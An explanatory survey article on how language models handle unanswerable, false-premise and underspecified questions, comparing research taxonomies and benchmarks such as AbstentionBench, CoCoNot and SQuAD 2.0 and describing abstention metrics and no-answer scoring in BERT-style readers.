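# Unanswerable, false-premise and ambiguous questions in language models

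## Questions that should not get a plain answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train some of these models to work as assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take questions in everyday language and write out answers. Much of the research on whether to trust those answers concerns what the models know. But the question can also be at fault. Perhaps nobody has the answer, or the question takes for granted something untrue, or it leaves out a fact on which the answer depends. Four short examples:

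- What is the capital of Australia?
- What was the first word that a human being ever spoke?
- Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?
- "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?"

The last two come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models withhold an answer when they should.

"What is the capital of Australia?" can be answered completely with "Canberra". "What was the first word ever spoken?" can't be answered, because speech is far older than writing and left no record of its beginnings. Even a model trained on every book would have to make a word up. This question is unanswerable from all the world's knowledge, but a question can also be unanswerable from a given passage and easy to answer from an encyclopedia, so the source always needs to be stated.

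A yes-or-no question about winged leopards takes for granted that they exist, and both "yes" and "no" accept that assumption. An assumption built into a question in this way is called a presupposition, and here it is false. Knowing more about leopards would only make a model more certain that none have wings. A question about the right dose for a dog is underspecified if it leaves out her weight. At 5 mg per kilogram, she needs 40 mg if she weighs 8 kg and 150 mg if she weighs 30 kg, and even an expert veterinary pharmacologist could not tell which dose is right from the question alone.

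Underspecified questions are common in ordinary use. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) reports that more than 23% of 600 real chatbot queries were severely underspecified. That figure includes queries with missing preferences and constraints as well as missing facts, so it is only a rough guide to how often users ask questions like the one about the dog.

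### A defect in the question or ignorance in the model

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The models gave three different titles and three different years (2002, 2005 and 2007), all wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. The question is obscure but sound, meaning that everything it presupposes is true. The dissertation exists and has one title, which a library catalogue would list. The leopard question, by contrast, has no straight answer, even though a small child knows enough to deal with it.

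The two differ in whether more facts would help. If the model had every recorded fact, the dissertation question would become trivial, but the leopard question would not change. More data and better search help when the model lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues quantify how errors depend on data for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from one another. Their theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. No comparable result links performance on the question about the dog's dose to the amount of training text on prednisone.

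Surveys of the field also distinguish problems with the question from limits of the model. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines one function that scores how answerable a question is, based on the question alone, and another that scores the model's confidence, based on the question and the model's response. If either score is zero, the system should decline. (A third function covers refusals based on safety and other human values.) *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates what one model does not know from what no human knows, and a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous prompt. The distinction also applies to questions about a supplied text. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) points out that a model may fail to use the text properly, or the text may not contain enough information.

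*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes a single explanation for these cases, which is that a model that answers when it should have abstained has answered a different question from the one the user asked. This fits the dog example well, since "50 mg" is the correct answer for a 10 kg dog. It fits the dissertation example less well, since the three models seem to have understood the question but lacked the dissertation's title.

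The two problems sometimes overlap. The question "Why did Kalai finish his dissertation as late as 2005?" falsely presupposes that he finished it that year, and a model can detect this only if it has learned the correct year. The defect is in the question whether or not the model can detect it.

### Six ways to respond

An assistant facing a doubtful question has roughly six options. Each is right for some questions and serves the user poorly on others.

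| Response | Example | Cost when it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Give her 50 mg." | The user acts on an invented or ill-fitting answer, with no sign that anything was amiss |
| Abstain | "Nobody knows; speech left no record." | The user goes without an answer that the model could have given |
| Correct the assumption | "Leopards don't have wings." | If the assumption was true after all, the model has talked a user out of a correct belief |
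| Ask | "How much does she weigh?" | The user waits, and types out something that was obvious or did not matter |
| Answer under a stated reading | "If she weighs 10 kg, 50 mg." | A user with a different case in mind has to spot the condition and ask again |
| List answers by reading | "At 5 kg, 25 mg; at 10 kg, 50 mg; at 20 kg, 100 mg." | The user reads through cases that do not apply |

The problem in the first row is more serious when the assistant can act as well as talk. In its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, and recommends clarifying questions, where appropriate, as one safeguard. The problem in the last row is the effort of reading the reply. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* treats a long reply that hedges against every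 possibility as a failure in its own right, which a question about the user's situation could have prevented.

How to reply also depends on how many readings a question has. The model replies in *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a set of test conversations, follow a rule of thumb. They briefly describe each reading if there are two or three, only name them if there are four to eight, and ask what the user means if there are more. They all end by asking the user for more information. People face the same trade-off between completeness and speed. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) describes experiments built on scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Reciting the whole list is safe but slow, while a shorter answer requires guessing what the customer wants.

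Researchers often put several rows of the table under one heading. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it doesn't answer directly, including a clarifying question, a corrected assumption or a separate answer for each reading. Another language model, the LLM judge, labels each response; it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Because this category is broad, a high abstention rate can cover very different responses to users. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates responses to underspecified requests by whether the system asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the problem.

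In a small experiment, *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that anyone can download on 142 factual questions, each asked both in full and with the person or thing it was about removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Given the cut-down questions, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Of the 471 answers they did give, 52.0% were wrong, against 39.1% for the full questions, and only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Hedging phrases like "I think" gave little warning of errors, appearing in 27.3% of wrong answers to cut-down questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could be chance.

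The models in that experiment almost always either asked for clarification or answered as if the question were complete. The set-up may exaggerate this, because real users seldom leave out so much, and the researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which gave them little reason to list several readings. Some of the shortened questions also left enough clues to reach the intended answer, so not every plain answer was a guess.

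### How a language model is trained

Training proceeds in stages, and each can affect how a model treats a question like the one about the dog. In pretraining, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) outlines it, the model learns general language from a large collection of web pages, books and articles, usually by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to answer people. In instruction tuning, developers train it to produce good responses to a set of example requests. If some of the examples respond to an incomplete request with a question, the model may learn to do the same. Next comes preference training, which uses comparisons between responses. In one version, people rank responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model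 is trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. In another, direct preference optimization, the language model trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without the second model. The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, replaces the learned scorer with a fixed rule. For a mathematics problem, the rule might compare the model's final number with a stored solution. A model that answers "The problem is missing a figure" gets no reward under such a rule unless someone has stored that answer as the solution.

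The tests developers use to compare their models also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark each response simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining or asking a clarifying question earns zero, so a model always does better on average by guessing. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a model whose chance of being right is *p* can expect *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points, which is more than the zero for abstaining only when *p* exceeds 0.9.

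The threshold suits the dissertation question but helps less with the dog question, because a model that follows it can at best say "I don't know" when the owner needed it to ask for the dog's weight. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. If a user asks about phones but means landlines, and the model talks about cellphones, their definition of error does not cover this, because neither the prompt nor the response shows what the user meant. Such a question is ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more distinct readings with different answers.

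### Abstention recall and precision

Abstention recall and abstention precision measure how well a model's abstentions match the questions that call for them. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions call for abstention, and a model abstains on 30 questions, including 24 of those 40. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, here 24 out of 40, or 60%. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were called for, here 24 out of 30, or 80%. Either number is easy to inflate on its own. For example, a model that refuses every question on this test has a recall of 100% but a precision of 40%.

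The formula in Wen and colleagues' survey computes recall differently, adding to the denominator the wrong answers a model gives to answerable questions. If the model above also got 14 answerable questions wrong, its recall by that formula would fall from 60% to 24 out of 54, about 44%. There is a case for counting these errors, since the model would have done better to abstain than to answer wrongly. But counting them mixes the model's ignorance with defects in the questions, and the resulting figures can't be compared with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who leave these errors out.

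The same mixture makes precision hard to interpret. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers and gave each to eight current models in two forms, one with the correct option and one with a wrong option in its place. Both forms allowed the model to abstain. When the correct option was present, abstention rates ran from 0.0% to 63.0%. ChatGPT Astra had the highest rate, and it abstained about 74% of the time when the correct option was missing. That recall is respectable, but the two rates imply a precision of only about 54%, on a test where abstaining at random would give 50%. Astra nevertheless had the best overall score of the eight, and its answers were right more often than any other model's. Many of its "false" abstentions may have been on questions it could have answered only by guessing.

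## Why a question may lack a determinate answer

The questions about the dog's dose, the winged leopards and the first word ever spoken each lack a plain answer for a different reason. Several research groups have listed such reasons so that they could collect questions of each kind and test models on them. The lists have four reasons in common: a false presupposition, a missing or unclear detail, a matter of personal opinion, and an answer that nobody knows. They differ on borderline cases, which include some ordinary questions, such as "Who is the best president?"

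### Three classification schemes

In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) collected 3,437 questions without definitive answers, which they called Known Unknown Questions. They began with unsorted questions from the web and from paid online workers, and grouped them by common features into six categories: the future (19.2% of the final set), unsolved problems (12.7%), controversial questions (19.7%), false assumptions (15.1%), counterfactuals (16.5%) and ambiguous questions (16.8%). They then asked workers to write a question for a given category and explain why its answer is unknown. Three workers checked each question's category, and the majority decided. The checkers saw the suggested category first and were told to select it if they agreed, so their votes are weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that people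 could dispute the categories.

CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues published in 2024 with *The Art of Saying No*, covers all kinds of requests that an assistant should not simply comply with. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes CoCoNot as having five broad categories (incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported, humanizing and safety) and 26 subcategories. A humanizing request treats the model as a person, for instance by asking its opinion on climate change. An unsupported request needs an ability that the model lacks, such as handling sound when it works only with text. The test set has 1,000 requests that a model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer.

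Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench largely from existing data sets, including parts of these two, and sorted them into six scenarios:

- Answer unknown: the question has no documented, commonly agreed answer, and further detail would not supply one.
- False premise: the question rests on an incorrect statement.
- Stale: the question concerns recent events, so the answer in the model's training text may be out of date.
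- Subjective: the correct answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience.
- Underspecified context: the material that comes with the question lacks a key detail.
- Underspecified intent: the question itself leaves unclear what the user wants.

They say the scenarios are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Where they put the older data also shows how the schemes correspond. In the table below, the CoCoNot column uses their names for CoCoNot's parts.

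| Reason for not answering plainly | Known Unknown Questions | CoCoNot | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question assumes something false | False assumption | False presumptions | False premise |
| Nobody knows | Future unknown; unsolved problem | Unknowns | Answer unknown |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | Controversial | Subjective | Subjective |
| The question is unclear or incomplete | Ambiguous | Underspecification; incomprehensible | Underspecified intent |
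| The accompanying text lacks a fact | No class | No separate part | Underspecified context |
| The question is about a hypothetical case | Counterfactual | No separate part | Left out |
| The answer has changed since training | No class | Temporal | Stale |
| The request treats the model as a person | No class | Humanizing | Subjective |
| The model lacks the ability | No class | Unsupported | Answer unknown |
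| Complying could do harm | No class | Safety | Left out |

The schemes have the first four rows in common, but they are loose about what "unclear" means. *Knowledge of Knowledge* gives "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" as an example of an ambiguous question, while the form its workers saw gives it as an example of an underspecified one. The question has only one meaning, but it doesn't specify which watermelon. AbstentionBench has the opposite mismatch, since its "underspecified context" scenario includes ambiguous sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

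Staleness is a problem with the model's information rather than with the question, and a web search would fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues took a regularly updated set of questions on current affairs and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer changed between the editions of 28 October and 18 December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Anyone who followed the news could have answered those questions in December. *Answering the Wrong Question* uses much the same list of scenarios but has no class for stale answers. Known Unknown Questions also lacks one, and its instructions to workers give "How old is Tom Cruise?" as a question with a known answer, although the answer changes every year.

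Unsupported requests also fit badly under "answer unknown", because the answer may be widely known. For example, thousands of people may have heard a recording that a text-only model is asked to transcribe. Kirichenko and colleagues put such requests under a separate heading in their instructions to the LLM judge.

The humanizing category overlaps with several others. Jain and colleagues trained a model to begin each refusal with a marker for its CoCoNot category, then blocked one marker at a time. For the other categories, blocking a marker reduced refusals in that category and had little effect on the rest. This worked less well for the humanizing category, because the model refused many of the same requests under another category's marker. For example, a request for stock tips treats the model as an adviser with opinions, but answering it may also require today's prices and the user's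 current holdings, and a cautious developer may not want the model to give financial advice.

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, accept such overlaps and allow several labels for one refusal. Their 16 categories cover requests that a model cannot fulfil and requests that it should not. Wen and colleagues draw a related line. Their answerability score covers questions that are ambiguous, incomplete, beyond anyone's knowledge or short of context, while requests for the model's personal opinions come under human values. Only low answerability is a defect in the question.

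None of the three schemes has a class for questions that a model can only partly answer. If a passage gives the length of a bridge but not its cost, a user who asks for both should get the length and a note that the cost is missing. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), one team's account of a competition on answering questions from documents, reports 47 such questions out of 507, or about 9%.

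### Four checks, in order

AbstentionBench's definitions contain most of what a reader needs to classify a new question. Four checks, in the following order, cover the common cases and help the reader choose a response.

| Check | Result that shows a defect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Is a presupposition false? | Yes | Correct it, then answer the nearest sound question if there is an obvious one |
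| Would more detail from the user settle the answer? | Yes | Ask for it, answer under a stated reading, or list the answers by reading |
| Could two people who agree on all the facts still rightly give different answers? | Yes | Say that the answer depends on values or taste, and set out the main views or apply the user's own criteria |
| Does anyone know the answer? | No | Abstain, explain why nobody knows, and add whatever evidence there is |

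A question that passes all four checks has a determinate answer. A model that still can't give it lacks knowledge, as when it is asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation and can't give it. When the user supplies a text and wants an answer from it, the last check is instead whether the text contains the answer.

Presuppositions come first because a request for detail can reinforce a false one. An assistant that responds to the leopard question with "What kind of wings do they have?" has accommodated the presupposition, meaning that it has accepted it as true without comment. Values come before knowledge because "answer unknown", defined as a question without an agreed answer, would otherwise include every matter of taste, such as who the best president is. Saying "nobody knows" suggests that there is a fact to discover, as there is about the first word ever spoken but not about the best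 president.

A presupposition can lack support without being false. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes school mathematics problems to which researchers attached a premise that the problem does not support. Some of these premises supply a usable value, so a solver who accepts the premise can work out an answer. The paper calls this a legitimate conditional reading, since people in ordinary conversation tend to go along with what the asker states. When such a premise is unsupported but not false, a good response is to work out the answer and state that it depends on the premise.

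The check on detail should count only details the user could plausibly supply. A shopper weighing a watermelon can report its weight, but most people who ask about watermelons have no particular one in mind and would be better served by a typical range. A question also doesn't need more detail just because it has many right answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how well a request is specified from how many answers it allows. "Write a poem about AI" is well specified and has countless good answers, so a model should just write one.

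Which questions nobody can answer also changes over time. The form that Amayuelas and colleagues gave their workers used the top-performing stock of 2030 as an example of an unknowable answer, but anyone will be able to look it up in 2031.

### Hard cases

"When did the king of France last visit?" has two defects. France has no king, and the question does not say where the visit was to. Asking only "Visit where?" would leave the user believing that France has a king, so the correction has to come first. The correction may also lead to a question that can be answered. If the user is reading about royal visits to England, the last by a reigning French king was in 1844, when Louis-Philippe stayed with Queen Victoria at Windsor. A good reply would therefore say that France has had no king since 1848 and ask whether the user means a historical visit and, if so, to where.

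People who ask "Who is the best president?" usually want a recommendation or a reasoned view. The question arguably has a false presupposition, that one president is objectively the best, but so would every question of taste, including "What's the best pizza topping?", and correcting it would be pedantic. More detail would help, because the question names no country and no measure of success. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* counts "Which continent is the most diverse?" as underspecified for the same reason, since the answer depends on how one defines the key word. Statistics can settle which American president had the lowest average unemployment. If the user wants the best overall, two historians who agree on every fact may still weigh a war against an economic boom differently, so the model should explain the main cases instead of naming a winner. *Answering the Wrong Question*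 notes that a model may treat a subjective question as one about general public opinion. A model that named the president who leads the polls would be doing this, and would be answering a question the user had not asked.

Word problems with impossible quantities are harder to classify. For *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) had annotators edit ordinary school problems to produce 2,600 that lack a single determinate answer. In one, the reader must say how many triangles of zero height and zero width fit inside a square with two-inch sides. The problem presupposes that such triangles exist. Adding that the triangles are blue or right-angled does not help, because they still have no size; the dimensions have to change. The best reply is to point out the zeros and ask whether they are a mistake.

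Kirichenko and colleagues classify this whole collection as underspecified context, which they define as questions that more information would make answerable. That definition fits most of the collection. By Sun and colleagues' count, 32% of the problems lack key information, 49% have a vague quantity such as "some emails", and 5% end without a proper question. But 11% have unrealistic conditions like the zero-sized triangles, and in another 4% the question is about an object that the problem never mentions. In one of these, a man buys and sells oranges, and the question is how much profit he makes on each apple. On the most natural view, this question also has a false presupposition, and the helpful reply is that he sells oranges and makes 10 cents on each. So about 15% of the collection is in the wrong scenario if the first check is sound.

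A problem labelled with one defect can also have another. In Sun and colleagues' example of a problem without a proper question, a baker makes 13 cakes, sells 91 of them and buys 154 more, and the problem ends with "How many?" The response "How many what?" addresses the incomplete question but not the sale of 91 cakes out of 13. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2024) sorts such problems differently, into undefined variables, illogical scenarios, incorrect assumptions, misinterpreted units and inconsistent conditions. The baker's sale could fit at least two of these categories.

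A hypothetical question can look as if it has a false presupposition when it doesn't. "What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War?" supposes something untrue without taking it for granted. By contrast, an example from Amayuelas and colleagues' false-assumption category asks who would host the next Olympics "if Detroit hadn't been elected". It is worded as a counterfactual, but it takes for granted that Detroit was chosen, which is false, so the right response is to correct that assumption. Nobody knows the answer to the war question, but a flat refusal would be a poor reply to someone who wants an informed guess. Kirichenko and colleagues left the counterfactual questions out of AbstentionBench because it was unclear to them that a model should abstain.

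### Defining a class by cause or by response

The counterfactuals raise a more general problem, which is whether to group questions by their defect or by the best response to them. Grouping by response has practical advantages, because users see only the reply and a test needs a standard for a good one. *RefusalBench* (2025) alters questions or their accompanying texts so that a model should decline to answer, and assigns each kind of alteration an expected refusal code. "Where was Jane Smith buried?", paired with a text that describes her as alive, gets the false-premise code, as does a question about the weight of a square circle. The first assumption is factually false and the second is logically false, but a model should reject both, so a test of responses need not separate them.

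*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) separates three classes of question: those that break a formal rule, such as division by zero; those whose answer the supplied evidence does not determine; and those with false premises. It argues that the reason a question has no acceptable answer determines which mechanisms inside the model are relevant. A researcher can confirm a broken rule from the rules alone, but confirming a false premise depends on both the facts and the question's wording. The paper gives "Why is CO2 composed of oxygen?" as an example of a false premise, but carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, so the premise is false only if "composed of" means "composed entirely of".

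There is a stronger case for defining classes by cause than by response, because the best response to the same defect varies with the situation. An assistant can ask what the dog weighs in a chat, but nobody can reply to a printed leaflet, so a table of doses by weight is better there. If the response defined the class, the same question would change class with the medium, even though its defect stayed the same. Researchers also disagree about how to classify responses. AbstentionBench counts a clarifying question as abstention, but Wen and colleagues don't include it among their five kinds (declining to assist, refuting the query, giving several perspectives, adding a disclaimer about risk, and admitting a lack of knowledge). Even RefusalBench's codes are named after causes, because a model must recognize that a premise is false before it can correct it.

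Knowing why a question lacks a determinate answer does not fully determine how a model should reply. In a problem from Sun and colleagues, Jack receives "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening, and the question is how many more he received in the afternoon and evening combined than in the morning. They label the problem unanswerable and treat an algebraic expression in a model's reply as a sign that the model noticed this. Yet 13 − *x*, where *x* is the number of morning emails, is correct whatever that number is. If a data set listed "missing quantity" as the cause and both "13 − *x*" and "How many came in the morning?" as good replies, a model would get credit for either.

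## When the given text does not contain the answer

A passage on medieval history states that Schuenemann and colleagues concluded in 2011 that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. A reader asks, "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" The passage doesn't contain the answer, which is Alexandre Yersin, who identified the bacterium in 1894. A system that has to answer from the passage should therefore abstain. Its most likely mistake is to answer "Schuenemann", the only scientist the passage names.

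There are good reasons to require a system to answer only from the given text. Someone who gives an assistant a rental contract and asks about the notice period wants to know what this contract requires. If the contract doesn't mention notice, "30 days" is a bad answer even where 30 days is usual, because the user will assume it is a term of the contract.

A passage can contain an answer without stating it word for word. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* describes a user who has heard that a software toolchain is not available in South America, and a passage that lists it as available in São Paulo. Readers need to know where São Paulo is to see that the passage refutes the rumour, but most people would call the question answerable. A workable test is whether someone with ordinary background knowledge could point to the passage as the reason for the answer. "Yersin" fails that test because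 nothing in its passage supports the name, even if the reader already knows it.

### Questions written to have no answer

In extractive reading comprehension, a system answers a question by picking a span, an unbroken run of words, from a given passage. The best-known test is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Every question in version 1.1 had an answer in its passage, so a system could do well by finding the span that best fitted the question, without checking whether it was the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer.

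For each paragraph of an article, crowdworkers wrote up to five new questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives, and marked "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the plausible wrong answer. Workers also saw existing SQuAD questions about each paragraph, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

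Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the new questions and sorted them by why the passage gives no answer.

| Category | Share | What the passage says | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let the rainforest spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" |
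| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | The Third Assessment Report projected a rise of 9–88 cm | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee, then came back and held the city | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" |
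| Other gaps | 24% | A variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

Some of these questions have no answer because the passage contradicts their presuppositions. The most useful reply to the rainforest question is that, according to the passage, the rainforest spread. SQuAD 2.0 accepts only an abstention for this question, so a system gets no extra credit for identifying the false presupposition.

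The main measure on SQuAD is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "right and gray whales" and a system picks "gray whales", all of its words are correct but it has found only half of the answer's words, so its F1 is 67%, the harmonic mean of 100% and 50%. On an unanswerable question, a system scores 100% if it abstains and zero if it gives any answer.

The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested, DocQA with ELMo, had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0, based on the majority answer from about five people per question. A program that always abstains would score 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable. The best system's score was closer to that than to the human score. If the system had kept its 85.8 on the answerable questions but never abstained, it would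 have scored only about 44.

Plausible wrong answers account for some of the difficulty. About half of the wrong answers that systems and people gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers crowdworkers had marked. The variety of the crowdworkers' questions also makes them difficult. When the researchers replaced these questions with ordinary SQuAD questions altered by rule (a different name or number, an adjective turned into its opposite), the best system's F1 on development data was 89.6, compared with 67.6 on the crowdworkers' questions. The passage usually still contains a tempting answer to an altered question, which is the answer to the original. But the rules make the same few kinds of change every time, and a system trained on such changes can learn to spot them.

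### The no-answer score

A span-picking system scores every possible span and chooses the highest-scoring one. To let it abstain, developers add "the passage contains no answer" as another candidate for it to score. BERT, a language model Google researchers released in 2018, does this in a particularly simple way.

BERT turns each token of the question and passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its context. Developers put an extra token at the very start of the input, which gets a vector of its own, *C*. Training on SQuAD produces two further vectors, *S* for the start of an answer and *E* for the end. The dot product of *S* with a token's vector measures how well the answer could start at that token, and the dot product with *E* measures how well it could end there. If *T*ᵢ is the vector of the *i*-th token in the passage, then:

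- No-answer score = *S*·*C* + *E*·*C*
- Best span score = the highest value of *S*·*T*ᵢ + *E*·*T*ⱼ for any start *i* and end *j*, with *j* not before *i*
- The system answers if the best span score is greater than the no-answer score + *τ*, and otherwise abstains.

In training, the correct span for an unanswerable question is the start token alone, so the system learns to score that token highly when the passage contains no answer. The system answers only if the best span's score exceeds the no-answer score by more than the threshold *τ*.

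With invented scores, two questions about the plague passage might come out like this:

| | "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" | "In what year did Schuenemann and colleagues reach their conclusion?" |
|---|---|---|
| Best span | "Schuenemann et al." | "2011" |
| Best span score | 3.1 + 2.6 = 5.7 | 4.8 + 4.9 = 9.7 |
| No-answer score | 2.4 + 2.5 = 4.9 | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Margin | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| Result if *τ* = 0 | Answers, wrongly | Answers, correctly |
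| Result if *τ* = 1.5 | Abstains, correctly | Answers, correctly |

These scores are logarithms of relative probabilities, so a threshold of 1.5 means the best span must be about 4.5 (*e*<sup>1.5</sup>) times as probable as "no answer".

Developers choose *τ* by trying different values on held-out questions, which the system did not see in training. Suppose there are six such questions. The three answerable ones have margins of 7.8, 3.0 and 0.5, and the system ranks the correct span first for each. The three unanswerable ones have margins of 1.2, 0.8 and −2.0. With a threshold of 0, the system gets four of the six right because it wrongly answers two unanswerable questions. With a threshold of 1.5, it gets five right and wrongly abstains on one answerable question. With a threshold of 5, it wrongly abstains on two answerable questions and gets four right.

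The best threshold depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a tuned threshold did slightly better than taking the most probable outcome. They suggest this is because a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with about half of the test questions. The same mismatch can arise when a system goes into use. If a system abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, its abstention precision is 89% when half of all questions are unanswerable, but only 47% when one in ten is. Precision falls even though the system abstains on each type of question at the same rate as before.

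### Checking the candidate answer

*Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) addresses a problem caused by competition between the no-answer score and the span scores. Earlier systems turned all the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *z* is the no-answer score, its probability is *e*ᶻ divided by the sum of *e*ᶻ and the corresponding terms for every span. In the plague example, with the other spans ignored, a no-answer score of 4.9 against a span score of 5.7 gives "no answer" a probability of 31%. If the system becomes overconfident about "Schuenemann et al." and scores it at 7.7, that probability drops to 6%, even though the no-answer score has not changed.

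Hu and colleagues added two training objectives to their reader, the model that picks the answer span. The first trains it to find the best candidate span for every question, using the crowdworkers' plausible wrong answers as targets when the question is unanswerable. The second trains the no-answer score separately, as a yes-or-no judgement, so that the span scores can't interfere with it.

A second model, the verifier, then compares the question and the candidate answer with the one sentence that contains the candidate. Hu and colleagues reasoned that the mismatch is usually between a few words in the question and a few in the passage, such as "decline" and "spread out". The verifier produces its own probability that there is no answer, and the system averages it with the reader's. If the reader's probability is 31% and the verifier's is 90%, the average is 60.5%, so a system with a threshold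 of 50% abstains. The design is weak when the evidence is spread over several sentences, because the verifier receives only one of them.

The whole system had an F1 of 74.2 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, about eight points above DocQA with ELMo. The verifier contributed only a small part of that lead. On the development questions, it raised F1 from 73.7 to 74.8 with the best reader, and from 69.1 to 71.5 with a weaker reader that lacked ELMo's word representations.

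Hu and colleagues trained their reader and verifier as separate models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *U-Net*, argue that this is unnecessary, since finding an answer and checking it require the same understanding of the text. U-Net is a single network with an extra "universal node" between the question and the passage, which gathers information from both. The network learns three tasks together, with equal weight: an answer pointer marks the correct span, a no-answer pointer marks the universal node when there is no such span, and a verifier classifies the question as answerable or not. In use, the answer pointer proposes a span and the verifier's classification determines whether the network outputs it. The no-answer pointer is used only in training.

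U-Net's test F1 was 72.6 according to the body of the paper and 71.7 according to its abstract. Both are lower than Read + Verify's 74.2, so U-Net's advantage is simplicity rather than accuracy.

### What a high score on SQuAD 2.0 shows

Systems soon scored higher than people on the test. ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, reached an F1 of 92.2 in 2019, compared with 89.5 for people. The human figure comes from crowdworkers whose instructions allowed about a minute per question, so careful readers might well have done better. Even a perfect reader would lose three or four points to wrong labels if 7% of the supposedly unanswerable questions do have answers, as in the sample of 100.

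A high score can also come from cues in the wording. Rajpurkar and colleagues ruled out two easy cues by requiring each question to be on the passage's topic and each passage to contain something of the type the question asks for. Others may remain, because the crowdworkers wrote the questions with the passage in front of them and often made one by reversing or replacing a detail. For example, if "never" appears more often in their questions than in answerable ones, a system can gain points from that word alone. A system easily learned to spot changes made by rule, which suggests that it would also pick up any regular habits the crowdworkers had.

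People who ask a question to learn the answer usually have not seen the passage, so they do not build their questions around its gaps. In Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, a question may lack an answer simply because it is paired with the wrong page. Sulem, Hay and Roth reported in 2021 that a top system trained on SQuAD 2.0 did considerably worse on simple questions about events, and failed even when the passage contained nothing of the right type to mistake for an answer. They built that test themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about questions from real users, but it does show that skill at SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions need not carry over to easier ones of another kind.

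### Answers from retrieved documents

Current assistants mostly write their answers instead of picking spans. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages in a document collection, and a language model writes an answer based on them. The model typically abstains by writing that the documents do not contain the answer, so there is no separate no-answer score with a threshold to adjust. The model can also answer from facts it learned in pretraining. Given the plague passage, it may well answer "Yersin", which is true but not supported by the passage.

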